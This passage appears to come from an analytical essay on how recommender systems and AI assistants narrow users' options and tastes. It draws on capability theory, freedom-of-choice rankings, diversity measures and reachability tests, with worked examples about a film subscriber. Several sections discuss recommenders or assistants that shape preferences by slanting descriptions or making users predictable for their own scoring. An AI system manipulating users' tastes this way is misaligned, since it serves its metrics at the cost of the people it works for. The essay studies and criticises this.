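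In Maria's case, x includes her subscription and what she knows about the films, c includes her ability to judge a film from its description, and f might be scrolling or searching. The service can shrink Q without deleting a film, because her choices also depend on information. London and Heidari treat c and s as fixed during an interaction, but they note that people develop skills through practice, so a feed could also change c over a year.

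Under one proposal, any acceptable interaction must meet two conditions. First, the person must still have at least one way of living that reaches a minimum level of every basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten such capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play. Second, for each of the best lives the person could have led before the interaction, as judged by their own considered values, a life at least as good must still be available.

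Narrowing can satisfy both conditions, because the first permits any loss that leaves the person above the minimum and the second permits the loss of options the person doesn't value. London and Heidari also regard new options as only a weak benefit if those options don't matter to the person's life. Their example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone. Another thousand thrillers might benefit Maria just as little.

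Unlike the condition about basic capabilities, the condition about the best available lives depends on what the person wants, although it refers to considered values and not to passing desires. London and Heidari assume that these values don't change, and leave cases where they do to later work. If a service altered Maria's values until documentaries had no part in any life she considered best, it could then drop them without violating the condition. Above the basic minimum, the results of a system's influence can therefore count as acceptable under their model, just as they can under the idealized-preference standard.

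Their definition of deception covers some of these cases. Under it, one party deceives another by shaping the available information so that the other party chooses what the deceiver prefers, for instance by keeping them unaware that an option exists. This would apply to a service that hid documentaries because thrillers were cheaper to license, if Maria would otherwise have chosen a documentary. It applies less clearly to a service that dropped documentaries because it misread her clicks.

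### Capabilities and recommenders

Vineis and Tolomei (2026), in *From Engagement to Empowerment*, map the parts of a recommender to the concepts of the capability approach, partly to answer the criticism that the approach is too abstract for engineers to use. They say the mapping reveals "structural and recursive gaps" that limit users' real opportunities. In their view, research on fairness, diversity and transparency often covers stages of a recommender in isolation, and the capability approach could give this work a common purpose. They want developers to evaluate systems by more than engagement and to involve users in redesigning them.

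They emphasize recommenders that influence access to jobs and education, where missing an option can do far more harm than missing a film. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) also uses capabilities, to set ethical standards for advice on how to reverse an unfavorable automated decision. Conversion factors clearly matter there, because if a bank's software refuses someone a loan, advice to earn twice as much is useless unless the person has some way of doing so.

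In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), like Khosrowi and Beck, question the assumption that what users choose is good for them. They argue that surveys of user satisfaction don't solve the problem, because someone who has adapted to low vision or limited internet access may report the same well-being as someone without those disadvantages.

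Their main example is a man scrolling through his social media feed. They call endless scrolling an "unfreedom" because personalization keeps narrowing what he sees to what he has already chosen, and because a few dominant companies make it hard to switch platforms. Scrolling also takes time and energy away from meeting people in person.

They overstate the effect of personalization. In the field experiments, personalization narrowed what Spotify listeners chose but led WeChat readers to click on more unfamiliar topics. The difficulty of switching platforms is a better argument, because a capability set includes what people can get elsewhere. Even so, people who can close the app and call a friend are free not to scroll. Calling their scrolling an unfreedom requires evidence that they have trouble stopping. The experiment in which most people accepted binding limits on their phone use suggests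 that many people have this trouble, but also that a simple tool can restore some of their control.

### Counting options

Judging a system by the range it leaves people requires a way to compare ranges. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three plausible axioms:

1. Any two sets that contain only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
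2. A set of two different options offers more freedom than a set with just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which one offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts these axioms must rank sets by counting their options. By the first axiom, a traveler who can only take a train is as free as one who can only drive a blue car. If both travelers also get a red car, they are still equally free by the third axiom. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. The second and third axioms then imply that every larger set offers more freedom than every smaller one.

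Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, use the cars to show the weakness of this result. A second color clearly adds less to a traveler's freedom than a second means of transport. The two invented feeds also get the same count, since both contain ten items. If a film service added forty slightly different cuts of the same thriller, they would count as forty new options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the principle "naive". In a passage that Potoms and Lauwers quote, they also say that the option of being beheaded at dawn would not normally increase anyone's freedom.

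Most people do seem to judge freedom by counting options, however. In *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), 4,902 people in ten countries compared health insurance plans that covered different hospitals. When a plan added a hospital almost identical to the two it already covered, 72.9 percent said it gave the patient more freedom of choice, only slightly fewer than the 75.3 percent who said so when the new hospital was clearly different. Even when the new hospital was terrible, rated 20 percent for staff and 30 percent for comfort, 55.2 percent said it added freedom, though only 24.6 percent thought it made the plan better overall.

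People may therefore use "freedom of choice" to mean the number of options without thinking that the number alone determines how good a set is. They also care about more than the best option. Over 80 percent of the participants at least once preferred a plan they thought offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's.

### Measuring variety

An obvious improvement is to group similar options and count the groups. By this measure, the invented feed goes from five categories to two. But category B, with one slot, then counts for as much as A, with nine. Shannon entropy, which Holtz and colleagues used for podcasts, takes the shares into account:

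H = −Σ (p × ln p)

Here p is a category's share of the slots and ln is the natural logarithm. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power H gives the effective number of categories, which is how many equally common categories would have the same entropy. This number is easier to interpret than H itself.

At first, each of the five categories has a share of 0.2, so H is ln 5, or about 1.61, and the effective number is 5. A year later, A has a share of 0.9 and B a share of 0.1:

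H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

effective number = e^0.325 ≈ 1.4

| Measure | Original feed | Later feed |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 | 10 |
| Categories | 5 | 2 |
| Effective number of categories, by slots | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Effective number of categories, by expected clicks | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Entropy doesn't measure how different the categories are. Bervoets and Gravel point out that, by this measure, a world split evenly between two species of fly is as diverse as one split evenly between chimpanzees and seahorses. Similarly, a feed that is half football and half rugby would score the same as one that is half football and half local politics.

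Adding items can also reduce entropy. If the original feed gained thirty more items from A at the bottom, its effective number would fall from 5 to about 2.2, although the user could still see the same first ten items. Bervoets and Gravel find this odd at first but accept that it makes sense if diversity means an even balance. It may make sense for a feed too, because someone who scrolls through all forty items will mostly see A.

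Bervoets and Gravel's own rule compares sets by their two most dissimilar options. It distinguishes flies from chimpanzees, but it ignores every other option in the set. If walking and taking the train are the two most different ways to travel, the rule gives a person who can do only those as much variety as someone who can also cycle or drive. Bervoets and Gravel admit that this is counterintuitive. The two invented feeds would also tie if A and B happened to be the least similar of the five categories.

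All the measures that use categories also depend on where an analyst draws the boundaries, so they are only as good as the analyst's judgment about which differences matter. Suppose A is sport, and the analyst divides it into nine sports, each with one slot in the later feed. The later feed then has an effective number of 10. If the two items from A in the original feed cover different sports, that feed has an effective number of only 5.7, so the later feed looks more varied.

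Even with sensible categories, the fall from 5 to 1.4 describes what the user sees rather than what she is able to do. One person with this feed may also read two newspapers and search often, while another relies on the feed for everything. These two people have different capabilities despite identical exposure on the platform. A varied feed in a language someone can't read would also score well without giving that person any more options.

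### Weighing options by preference

Sen objected to counting because it ignores the quality of the options. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. If he may only hop home on one leg, he has less freedom than if he may only walk, yet the first axiom counts the two situations as equally free. Sen concluded that judgments about freedom must take preferences into account.

This creates a problem if preferences adapt. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella 2023) describes a man who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government then bans medical education, and he comes to prefer farming. Suppose we count only the available options that he ranks best overall. By his original preferences, he had one such option before the ban, medicine, and has none after it. By his adapted preferences, the best option is farming, which was available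 both times, so the ban seems not to have reduced his freedom.

Some theorists respond by counting the options that a reasonable person might prefer. Medicine would count for the farmer, and documentaries would count for Maria whatever she now likes. But as Costella notes, theorists haven't agreed on what makes a preference reasonable. The philosopher Constanze Binder proposed deriving reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values. This requires knowing how the options rank under each of those values, which even the person may not know.

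Costella argues that no such remedy is necessary. On her account, freedom is valuable partly because people express themselves by choosing, which they can do only if they have a meaningfully different option to reject. She thinks an option adds to this value if the person can compare it with their favorite, isn't indifferent between the two, and has at least one concern by which it isn't worse.

The farmer can compare medicine with farming and isn't indifferent between them. If he still cares about healing people, he has a reason to choose medicine, although he now gives that reason less weight. Medicine therefore counts as an option that matters even by his adapted preferences. He had two such options before the ban and has one after it, so judging by the range of options detects the loss without correcting what he wants.

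Maria might prefer a thriller every night and still be curious about the world. If so, that one remaining concern is enough for documentaries to add to the value of her options. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the earlier calculations, where her old tastes often had to return almost completely before she would prefer a varied feed.

But Costella relies on accounts of adaptation in which a person's underlying concerns still rank the options as they did before. She acknowledges that her argument doesn't cover what she calls higher-order adaptation, where society has shaped the concerns themselves. In her example, a woman in a conservative society ranks a miniskirt below a long dress by every concern she has. Being able to wear the miniskirt may add to her freedom, but by Costella's test it adds nothing to her self-expression. If the film service also wore down Maria's curiosity,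 being able to watch documentaries could likewise stop adding to her self-expression.

The ban on medical education also removes a career entirely, whereas the film service keeps documentaries in its catalogue. Before applying any of these rankings to Maria, we would have to decide whether her options still include films that she could search for but never sees.

### Choice overload

More options can make people worse off. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options. In another experiment, by Le Lec and Tarroux, people valued a menu less than its best item, possibly because they feared choosing the wrong item.

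A defender of the range-of-options criterion can reply that an option counts only if a person can really take it up. If a service adds so many titles that Maria gives up looking, it has narrowed her range, even though its catalogue has grown.

This answers the problem of long menus but not the problem of temptation, since people take up tempting options all too easily. The defender can treat the ability to exclude an option as itself a capability. A user who hides gambling videos, and could bring them back, has used her freedom. London and Heidari similarly accept software that stops a drunk person from sending messages, if that person installed it beforehand and the restriction is brief and limited.

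### Paternalism

Concern for Maria's range of options need not be paternalistic, even if she is happy with thrillers. The capability approach is about what she can watch, and she remains free to ignore every documentary. She may also want to keep the option of watching them in case her tastes change.

London and Heidari would allow paternalism in rare cases. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend grabs his hand and pulls him off. She is justified because she knows where he wants to go, he has overlooked a fact that would change his mind, she has no time to tell him, and pulling him off does less harm than the wrong train would. A film service that replaced Maria's thrillers with documentaries for her own good would fail this test, because it could tell her about the documentaries instead.

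When a slate has only ten slots, offering more variety still means showing less of something else. Suppose the later version of the invented feed gives one slot each to C, D and E, taking all three from A. The effective number of categories rises from 1.4 to 3.4, but expected clicks fall by 28 percent, from 7.6 to 5.45 a day. A user who is content with A gives up some of what she wants for options she may never use. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the categories. Giving up three slots is easier to justify for news about local schools or a coming flood than for three more kinds of celebrity gossip.

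### Who decides which options are valuable?

Nussbaum gives a list of basic capabilities, while Sen leaves the selection more open. In *The Case for a Foundational Capability of Participation*, Siddle (2025) considers Sen's approach under-specified and Nussbaum's prescriptive, and tries to reconcile them with a two-tier structure in which the capability to participate comes first.

Sgarro and Ramachandran favor public deliberation, in which people examine their preferences critically instead of just adding them up. They think the capability approach best suits digital public spaces such as social media, because customers in a market economy don't usually get to decide what a company sells. On that view, the public has a stronger claim to a say in how a social media feed ranks news than in which films a streaming service recommends.

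Deliberation doesn't fully escape adapted preferences. As the LibreTexts chapter points out, a group with low aspirations may leave a capability off its list because its members believe they could never have it. People whose feed has made them indifferent to local politics might likewise leave it off. This is less of a danger for basic needs, such as being able to find out about health care or an election, since almost any group would include them. The range-of-options criterion is therefore easier to defend for such information than for a varied selection of films.

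### Doubts about the label

Calling a preference adaptive can also be mistaken or insulting. The philosopher Serene Khader limits the term to preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions unfavorable to it, and that we think the person would not have formed under better conditions. Maria's taste for thrillers is consistent with her basic flourishing, so it isn't adaptive in this sense. The term might fit someone who has stopped wanting any information about their own illness.

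Khader warns of three mistakes that people make when they look for adaptive preferences in others. They may treat an outside constraint as a psychological one, as when an analyst decides that a reader has lost her taste for long articles, though she works two jobs and has no time to read them. They may overlook a trade-off, such as avoiding the news to sleep better. Or they may fail to recognize flourishing in another culture or class, which is a risk for anyone who assumes that documentaries are better for people than soap operas.

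The evidence is mixed on how common adaptive preferences are. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the idea. Tania Burchardt found more support in the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to. This finding is about schooling, so it doesn't show whether a feed has a similar effect.

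Someone who judges a feed by the range of options often doesn't need to call users' preferences defective. They can show that users have lost an effective option by showing that users can't find it or take it up. Cases where people have an option and don't use it are harder. Robeyns notes that the capability approach normally respects this as their own decision, but this may be a mistake if they have come to believe that the option isn't for them. In such cases, Khader recommends talking with the people concerned. A researcher who suspected that a feed had made its users indifferent to local politics would first ask them how this affected their lives, and might learn that they get their local news from a neighbor.

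## In which cases do the two standards disagree?

An AI assistant that handles dozens of requests a day can't interview its users about each one, so it needs a rule for when to widen their options. Suppose one assistant follows the idealized-preference standard and does what a calm, well-informed version of the user would want. Another follows the range-of-options criterion and tries to keep a wide set of valuable options within the user's reach. The table compares them in five cases, four of which involve Maria, the imaginary subscriber to a film service.

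| Case | Guided by idealized preferences | Guided by range |
|---|---|---|
| Options narrow, tastes stay the same: documentaries vanish from Maria's slate, but she still wants them | Restores them, because she would choose some | Restores them, because she can no longer easily find them |
| Tastes shift, options stay open: she loses interest in documentaries that she can still find and judge | Tries to revive her interest only if she would want that on reflection | Does nothing, because she can still watch them |
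| Both narrow together: documentaries vanish and she loses interest | Leaves them out, unless reflection would revive her interest | Restores some, because she can no longer easily find or judge them |
| The user asks for the narrowing: a recovering gambler blocks betting content | Keeps the block, even when he has an urge to lift it | Lifts the block on request, unless it counts the power to bind oneself |
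| The system widens options the user finds tiresome: Maria asks for one film and gets eight unusual ones | Suggests fewer, unless she would be glad of them on reflection | Goes on suggesting all eight, as long as she can take them up |

### When only the options narrow

If Maria still wants the missing documentaries, the two assistants act alike for different reasons. They disagree when the person would not have chosen the missing option anyway. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill whose favorite career is civil engineering. If that is the only career open to her, she still gets what she would have picked from a long list. An assistant that considers only which job she would choose on reflection finds nothing missing, while one guided by the range of options counts the closed careers as a loss.

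The philosopher Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, doubts that every closed option is a loss. He doesn't want to trek to the South Pole, eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk or scratch his neighbor's dog at the exact moment it itches most, and he doesn't expect ever to want to, so it makes no difference to him whether he could. He asks why a capability should count as valuable for someone who, after full deliberation, doesn't value it at all. Defenders of range count only valuable options, so they can agree that being unable to scratch the dog is no loss, but they then have to explain what makes the careers closed to Jill valuable.

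### When only the tastes change

Suppose the documentaries stay on Maria's first screen. She knows what they are about and could pick a good one in a minute. Her assistant describes every thriller enthusiastically and every documentary accurately but flatly, and after a few months she no longer wants documentaries. Her capability set has not shrunk, so the range-of-options criterion gives no reason to object. Similarly, someone talked into fasting by a persuasive friend could still eat.

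The economist Robert Sugden's version of the range test, proposed in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), misses this case by design. His *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes the criterion as each person's opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. Sugden doesn't require those preferences to be consistent, because behavioral economists have found that people's preferences often aren't. His "responsible agent" regards her future preferences as her own, even if they aren't the ones she would now like to have. If Maria thought of herself this way, she would have no complaint about her new tastes.

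Foster distinguishes between limiting someone's options, which he calls agenda manipulation, and distorting what they want, which he calls preference manipulation. In one version of Jill's story, a village chieftain presses her to adopt his preferences. Foster's measures of range assume that nobody has interfered with the choice in this way, so they can't detect such pressure. *The limits of opportunity-only* (Dold and Rizzo, 2021) makes the related argument that Sugden's criterion largely neglects both how choices depend on context and the abilities people need to find their way through a set of options.

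Defenders of range could answer that forming one's own preferences is itself a capability, since Nussbaum's list includes practical reason. That argument would cover an assistant that deceived Maria or wore her down until she stopped thinking about what to watch. It is harder to apply to an assistant that merely praised thrillers, because film critics do that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align AI systems not with users' preferences but with standards that suit each system's social role and that the people affected have agreed on. Such standards could forbid slanted descriptions regardless of which films Maria ended up liking.

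The assistant can use the idealized-preference standard to detect the change by asking whether Maria would still find documentaries dull if she knew about the slanted descriptions and had seen fair ones. If she would, her taste meets the standard even though the assistant produced it.

### When options and tastes narrow together

After a year of thrillers, Maria no longer comes across documentaries and has stopped wanting them. An assistant guided by the range of her options shows her some again anyway, while the other assistant does so only if she would want them again if she reflected on it.

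Arneson's distinction between "first-best" and "second-best" preferences affects how likely this is. First-best preferences are those a person would have after ideal deliberation if it could correct their actual preferences without difficulty. Second-best preferences also take into account how strongly the person would resist the advice, how hard that resistance would be to overcome and how likely anyone is to try. In his example, someone has a firmly fixed taste for cheap thrills that has no place in their first-best preferences. A friend who wants to do them the most good should probably give them a bottle of jug wine for their birthday instead of a volume of Shelley's poems.

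Arneson measures people's opportunities by their second-best preferences, which makes sense for a friend who had no part in forming their tastes. But a film service helps form Maria's taste for thrillers, and the more firmly it fixes that taste, the harder it becomes to revive her interest in documentaries and the stronger the case for giving her another thriller. Her first-best preferences might still favor documentaries, but the service would gain nothing under Arneson's measure by acting on them.

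### When the user asks for the narrowing

The two standards disagree when a recovering gambler asks his assistant on Monday to keep betting content out of his feed, then asks for it back on Friday night. An assistant that follows his idealized preferences refuses, because he made the first request calmly and knew what betting does to him. An assistant that considers only how many options he has that night brings the content back.

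Removing an option can make a person better off, even by their own judgment. Suppose the gambler values an evening without betting at 5 and an evening spent betting at −40, and that he gives in one evening in five when betting content is in his feed. His average evening is then worth −4 (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40), compared with 5 if the block keeps him from betting. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives a mathematical model of how people choose between sets of options, in which a person may want to keep options open in some circumstances and rule them out in others.

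Sugden's theory has trouble with people who want to restrict their own options. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (2007), he gives zero value to opportunities to constrain oneself. He adds that a competitive market tends to supply both the constraint and the means of escaping it. An assistant that installs a block on Monday and removes it on Friday does much the same. Sugden accepts that some people would choose to have others restrain them, for example to resist passing impulses to consume harmful and addictive products, but he considers such cases exceptional. In *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022), Fumagalli replies that people often restrict themselves, and the experiment with binding limits on phone use supports him.

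An assistant guided by range can get the gambler's case right if it counts the power to bind oneself as an option. A block that he can lift with one tap won't help him on Friday. If he can't lift it for a week, he has fewer options on Friday, but he can commit on Monday to not gambling on Friday, which he otherwise couldn't do.

The gambler's willpower matters too. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson argues that people don't have truly equal opportunities if they differ in their ability to make and carry out prudent choices, unless society compensates for the difference, for example with guardrails at a cliff edge. If the gambler can't reliably hold on to his wages while betting content is on the screen, the block gives him an effective option that he lacked.

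But a person can also use up her power to bind herself in a single bad decision. Suppose a new member of a political movement asks her assistant to hide all criticism of it for ten years. An assistant guided by the range standard has good reason to offer her a month instead, because ten years would take away most of her chances to reconsider. The idealized-preference standard supports the shorter block only if a better-informed version of her would doubt the movement or her own judgment.

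### When more options are tiresome

Maria asks for one film, and the assistant gives her eight from eight countries, with a paragraph about each. She finds this exhausting. An assistant guided by her idealized preferences would shorten the list, unless she would welcome the variety if she knew the films. Arneson's theory supports this, because it counts people's preferences about the range of options they face, as well as about the options themselves.

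Sugden doubts that too much choice is a common problem. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, shoppers at a supermarket tasting booth were less likely to buy jam when they could sample 24 kinds than when they could sample 6. Sugden notes that later research did not replicate the result, and that Walmart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges of products.

But Sugden regards learning new preferences as a secondary concern for most people. The economist Christian Schubert had proposed judging institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden asks readers to imagine doing their weekly shopping at either a supermarket that sells everything they normally buy, with a wide if unexciting range of other things, or a niche shop that sells only a few esoteric products they have never tried. By that reasoning, an assistant should make sure that Maria can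 get an ordinary thriller before it tries to teach her new preferences.

Some of the eight films may add nothing of value. Costella describes an Italian scholar whose Italian side prefers espresso and whose scholarly side prefers americano, but who would be equally happy to let a coin toss decide. On Costella's account, having both drinks on the menu doesn't help her express herself, because she doesn't care which she gets. If Maria would toss a coin between two of the films, the assistant can drop either one.

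An assistant guided by range can keep the unusual films available to Maria without being tiresome, by naming one film and adding that it has some less familiar ones if she is curious. With that change, the two assistants behave almost identically. They differ only if Maria never takes up the offer and would rather not hear it again.

### Would an informed user want flexibility anyway?

Defenders of the idealized-preference standard can argue that it already covers whatever is worthwhile in the range-of-options standard. A well-informed Maria would know that her tastes may change, so she would want to keep some options open. If so, an assistant that seems to need a second standard has failed to work out what she would want.

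Arneson develops a version of this view. He pictures a person's possible lives as a tree, with a range of options at each branch, and measures opportunity by how well the branches would satisfy her ideally considered preferences. People have equal opportunity for welfare if their trees offer equal prospects and they are equally able to use them. Opportunity matters a great deal in his theory, but only because of what people would want. He thinks giving it any further value would require a "perfectionist" doctrine, on which some things are good for people whatever they prefer, and he considers such doctrines indefensible.

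Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, shows how a desire for a range of options can come from preferences. He studies people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. They regard a menu as at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. A person can have that strict preference if she is unsure of her future tastes. If she knew what she would want later, the menu with her favorite item would be as good to her as the two combined.

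In a simple version of this idea, the value of a menu is the expected value of its best item:

value of menu = Σ (probability of a taste × value of the best item for someone with that taste)

Suppose Maria has a 60 percent chance of loving thrillers (A) next month and a 40 percent chance of loving documentaries (B). The kind she loves will be worth 10 to her and the other kind 2.

A alone = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

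A and B = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

Keeping B therefore adds 3.2, even though she will probably prefer A. The assistant can reach this result by accounting for uncertainty about what she will want, without assuming that variety is good for her or that she cares about freedom.

### A system that makes people predictable

Now suppose that months of thrillers raise Maria's chance of loving A to 98 percent.

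| Chance of loving A | Value of A alone | Value of A and B | What B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.8 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 98% | 9.84 | 10 | 0.16 |

Keeping B now adds only a twentieth as much value as before. If keeping B on the menu takes away 1 point, perhaps because B uses a slot that something else could fill, then B is worth keeping at 60 percent but not above 87.5 percent, and so not at 98 percent. A system that makes people predictable therefore removes the reason to keep their options open, which it should have respected.

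In this calculation, changing the user even scores higher than serving her as she is. Keeping both kinds of film for the uncertain Maria yields 9 after the deduction for the slot, while making her predictable and offering only thrillers yields 9.84. Krueger and colleagues found that a recommender can have an incentive to make its users easier to predict, and here the measure of what is good for the user creates the same incentive.

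Foster compares menus without using probabilities. On his measure, one menu offers more "effective freedom" than another if it is at least as good for every taste the person might turn out to have and better for at least one. His example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who wants dance scenes on some nights and fight scenes on others. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting gives her more freedom than a choice between two compromises, even though she ranks every film differently in the two moods.

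Freedom by this measure is harder to erode. Even if there is only a 2 percent chance that Maria will want documentaries, offering both kinds still gives her more effective freedom than offering thrillers alone. But if the service reduces that chance to zero, only her favorite thriller counts. Foster's measure also doesn't depend on how the final taste comes about. He writes that nature, the person's mother, or the person could select it, and grants that which of them does may affect whether the choice was free.

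An assistant also could not tell from Maria's choices whether she had outgrown documentaries or the service had worn down her interest in them. Dekel and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a person's preferences between menus essentially determine the future tastes she acts as if she might have. If Maria turned down a cheap package of documentaries in December, an assistant could infer that she didn't expect to want them, but not why she had lost interest.

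### Putting the uncertainty back

A defender of the preference standard might say that 2 percent is too low because it covers only next month. Suppose Maria loves only thrillers now but has a 2 percent chance each year of switching to documentaries for good. After ten years, the chance she has switched is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and keeping B would then add about 1.5, which is more than she loses by giving B the slot. A well-informed user should therefore object to losing options that would be hard to get back. This is a good reason to preserve Maria's ability to judge documentaries, which takes time to rebuild, but a weaker reason to reserve a slot tonight, because the service could restore the slot tomorrow. The service also influences the yearly 2 percent, and showing her more thrillers may lower it.

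The defender could instead assess the menu using the uncertainty Maria had before the service influenced her. Keeping B then adds 3.2, whatever has happened since. But people also become predictable by learning about themselves. A student who has settled on the cello may once have been very unsure of her tastes, but it would be odd to tell her to keep up her trumpet lessons because of that earlier uncertainty. The defender needs to separate uncertainty that a person has resolved for herself from uncertainty that a system has removed, which again requires choosing a baseline.

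Another reply is that the idealized user values freedom for itself. Many people seem to, judging by the study of health insurance plans by Ferreira and colleagues. In the example with the 98 percent chance, Maria would have to value the freedom to choose documentaries at more than 0.84 points to justify the slot. If she does, the preference standard protects her, but the service might weaken that preference just as it weakened her interest in documentaries.

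The defender could avoid this by stipulating that every idealized user values freedom, whatever the actual user is like. The preference standard would then always give weight to range, but only because the defender had added it. The defender would also have to answer Arneson's question of why something should count for a person who gives it no value after full deliberation. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* goes further and argues that freedom of choice isn't valuable for itself. It defends each of a set of conditions by assuming that freedom does have such value, then shows that the conditions can't all be true together.

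Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, bases the case for range on people's considered judgments about opportunity instead of their considered preferences, so the case doesn't rest on which films Maria wants. People who don't know what they will want next year may still agree that it is in their interest to be able to get it. This judgment doesn't depend on whether the chance of loving thrillers is 60 or 98 percent, so a system can't weaken it just by making tastes predictable.

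Because Sugden's criterion doesn't depend on people's preferences, it can rank two sets of options only if one contains everything in the other and something more, as Fumagalli points out. It ranks a feed with an added documentary above the same feed without it. But a ten-slot feed has to drop something, such as a thriller, to add a documentary, and the criterion can't compare the two versions. Fumagalli adds that the variety of options is hard to measure reliably without information about people's preferences.

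Arneson concedes in a note that a theory based on satisfying preferences seems to need an account of healthy preference formation that doesn't itself rest on preferences. He therefore warns against too quickly dismissing the value of a capability that a person doesn't value, because developing and using various capacities may be part of forming preferences in a healthy way. If he is right, being able to follow and judge a documentary might be good for Maria even if she will almost certainly never want to watch one.

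## How can narrowing be measured and limited?

To protect Maria's ability to find and judge documentaries, a film service would first need to know whether she is losing that ability. It can't tell this from her viewing record alone. A designer or auditor can learn more by comparing her with users who get a different recommender, or by working out what the recommender would show her if she behaved differently.

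### Held-out groups

A platform creates a held-out group by randomly excluding some users from a change. Comparing this group with other users measures the effect of the change relative to whatever the held-out users get instead. Netflix periodically withholds new versions of its recommender from a small share of subscribers, so the experiment that Aridor and colleagues analyzed measured the effect of two months of improvements, not of personalization itself.

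Measuring the effect of personalization requires a held-out group whose feed isn't personalized. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian social media platform, in which randomly picked content replaced the personalized feed. Researchers outside a platform can run a similar experiment on a smaller scale. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* sets out a design for a three-month study of 500 Americans, in which a browser extension replaces some of their YouTube recommendations with the generic ones a logged-out visitor would get.

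A platform can learn more about preferences from a held-out group if it later gives everyone the same feed. In the invented feed with ten slots a day, suppose some users keep the original, even feed for a year, their tastes don't change, and they click on 3.6 items a day. The other users get the narrowing feed for a year and then return to the original one, where they click on 2.9 items a day. Both groups now see the same mix of items, so the current mix can't explain the difference. The second group also clicks more often on items from category A and less often on items from every other category. To find out how much of the difference comes from a lack of knowledge, the platform could give half of the second group good descriptions of a few items from category C.

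However, small trials of a more varied feed can mislead. Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that platforms test new algorithms on user data that the existing algorithm has shaped. A varied feed might do badly in a trial partly because the system has little data on how people respond to unfamiliar items.

### What could Maria reach?

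Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, propose a test that needs no second group and no prediction of what users will do. An item is reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would make the system recommend it. The test looks for the easiest such change:

minimize the cost of changing the ratings, provided that the system then recommends the item

They apply it to recommenders that describe every item and every user by a list of numbers. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose Maria's service uses two numbers, roughly for thrillers and documentaries, and recommends one film at a time from these four:

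- a thriller (3, 0)
- a documentary (0, 3)
- a cookery film (0, 0)
- a true-crime film (1, 1)

Maria's past ratings put her at (2, 0), so the thriller scores 6 (2 × 3 + 0 × 0) and the documentary scores 0. The test then takes four steps.

1. Decide what she can change. Here the service shows her a short documentary clip, and each star she gives it adds 0.5 to her second number.
2. Calculate the scores for each possible rating.
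3. Check which film comes first.
4. Record how far she had to depart from the rating the system expected.

| Maria's rating of the clip | Maria's numbers | Thriller | Documentary | Cookery film | True-crime film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stars | (2, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 stars | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 stars | (2, 2.5) | 6 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

She can reach the documentary only by giving the clip five stars. If the system expected two stars, the difficulty of reaching it is three, the gap between the two ratings. She can reach two of the four films, so her "amount of recourse", as Dean and colleagues call it, is 50 percent. If the service had shown her a thriller clip instead, her rating would have changed only her first number. The system would have recommended the thriller whatever rating she gave, so her recourse would have been 25 percent.

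Nobody can reach the true-crime film. Its numbers are the average of the other three films' numbers, so its score is always the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the highest of them. The cookery film comes first for someone whose two numbers are both negative, so three of the four films are available to at least one possible user.

Dean and colleagues ran the test on ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens. With 16 numbers per film, the model made about 60 percent of the films available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, it made about 99 percent available. The unavailable films tended to be less popular. The true percentages may be higher, because the researchers used a shortcut that can overlook available films.

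Users also have to do more to change what a more complex model recommends. When people could only react to five new films, the simpler models gave them more recourse than the complex ones. Reacting to five random films gave them slightly more recourse than reacting to the five with the highest predicted ratings. So showing Maria only the films she is predicted to like most can limit her in a way she won't notice, since her reactions to thrillers reveal little about her other tastes.

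Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the test to recommenders that choose partly at random. They calculate the highest probability of a recommendation that a user could achieve for each item:

reachability = the maximum, over all permitted actions, of the probability that the system recommends the item

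Dividing this by the probability if Maria does nothing special gives the "lift", a measure of her control. The two measures can differ. For example, a system that recommends at random gives every item some chance of being recommended, but Maria's actions don't change that chance.

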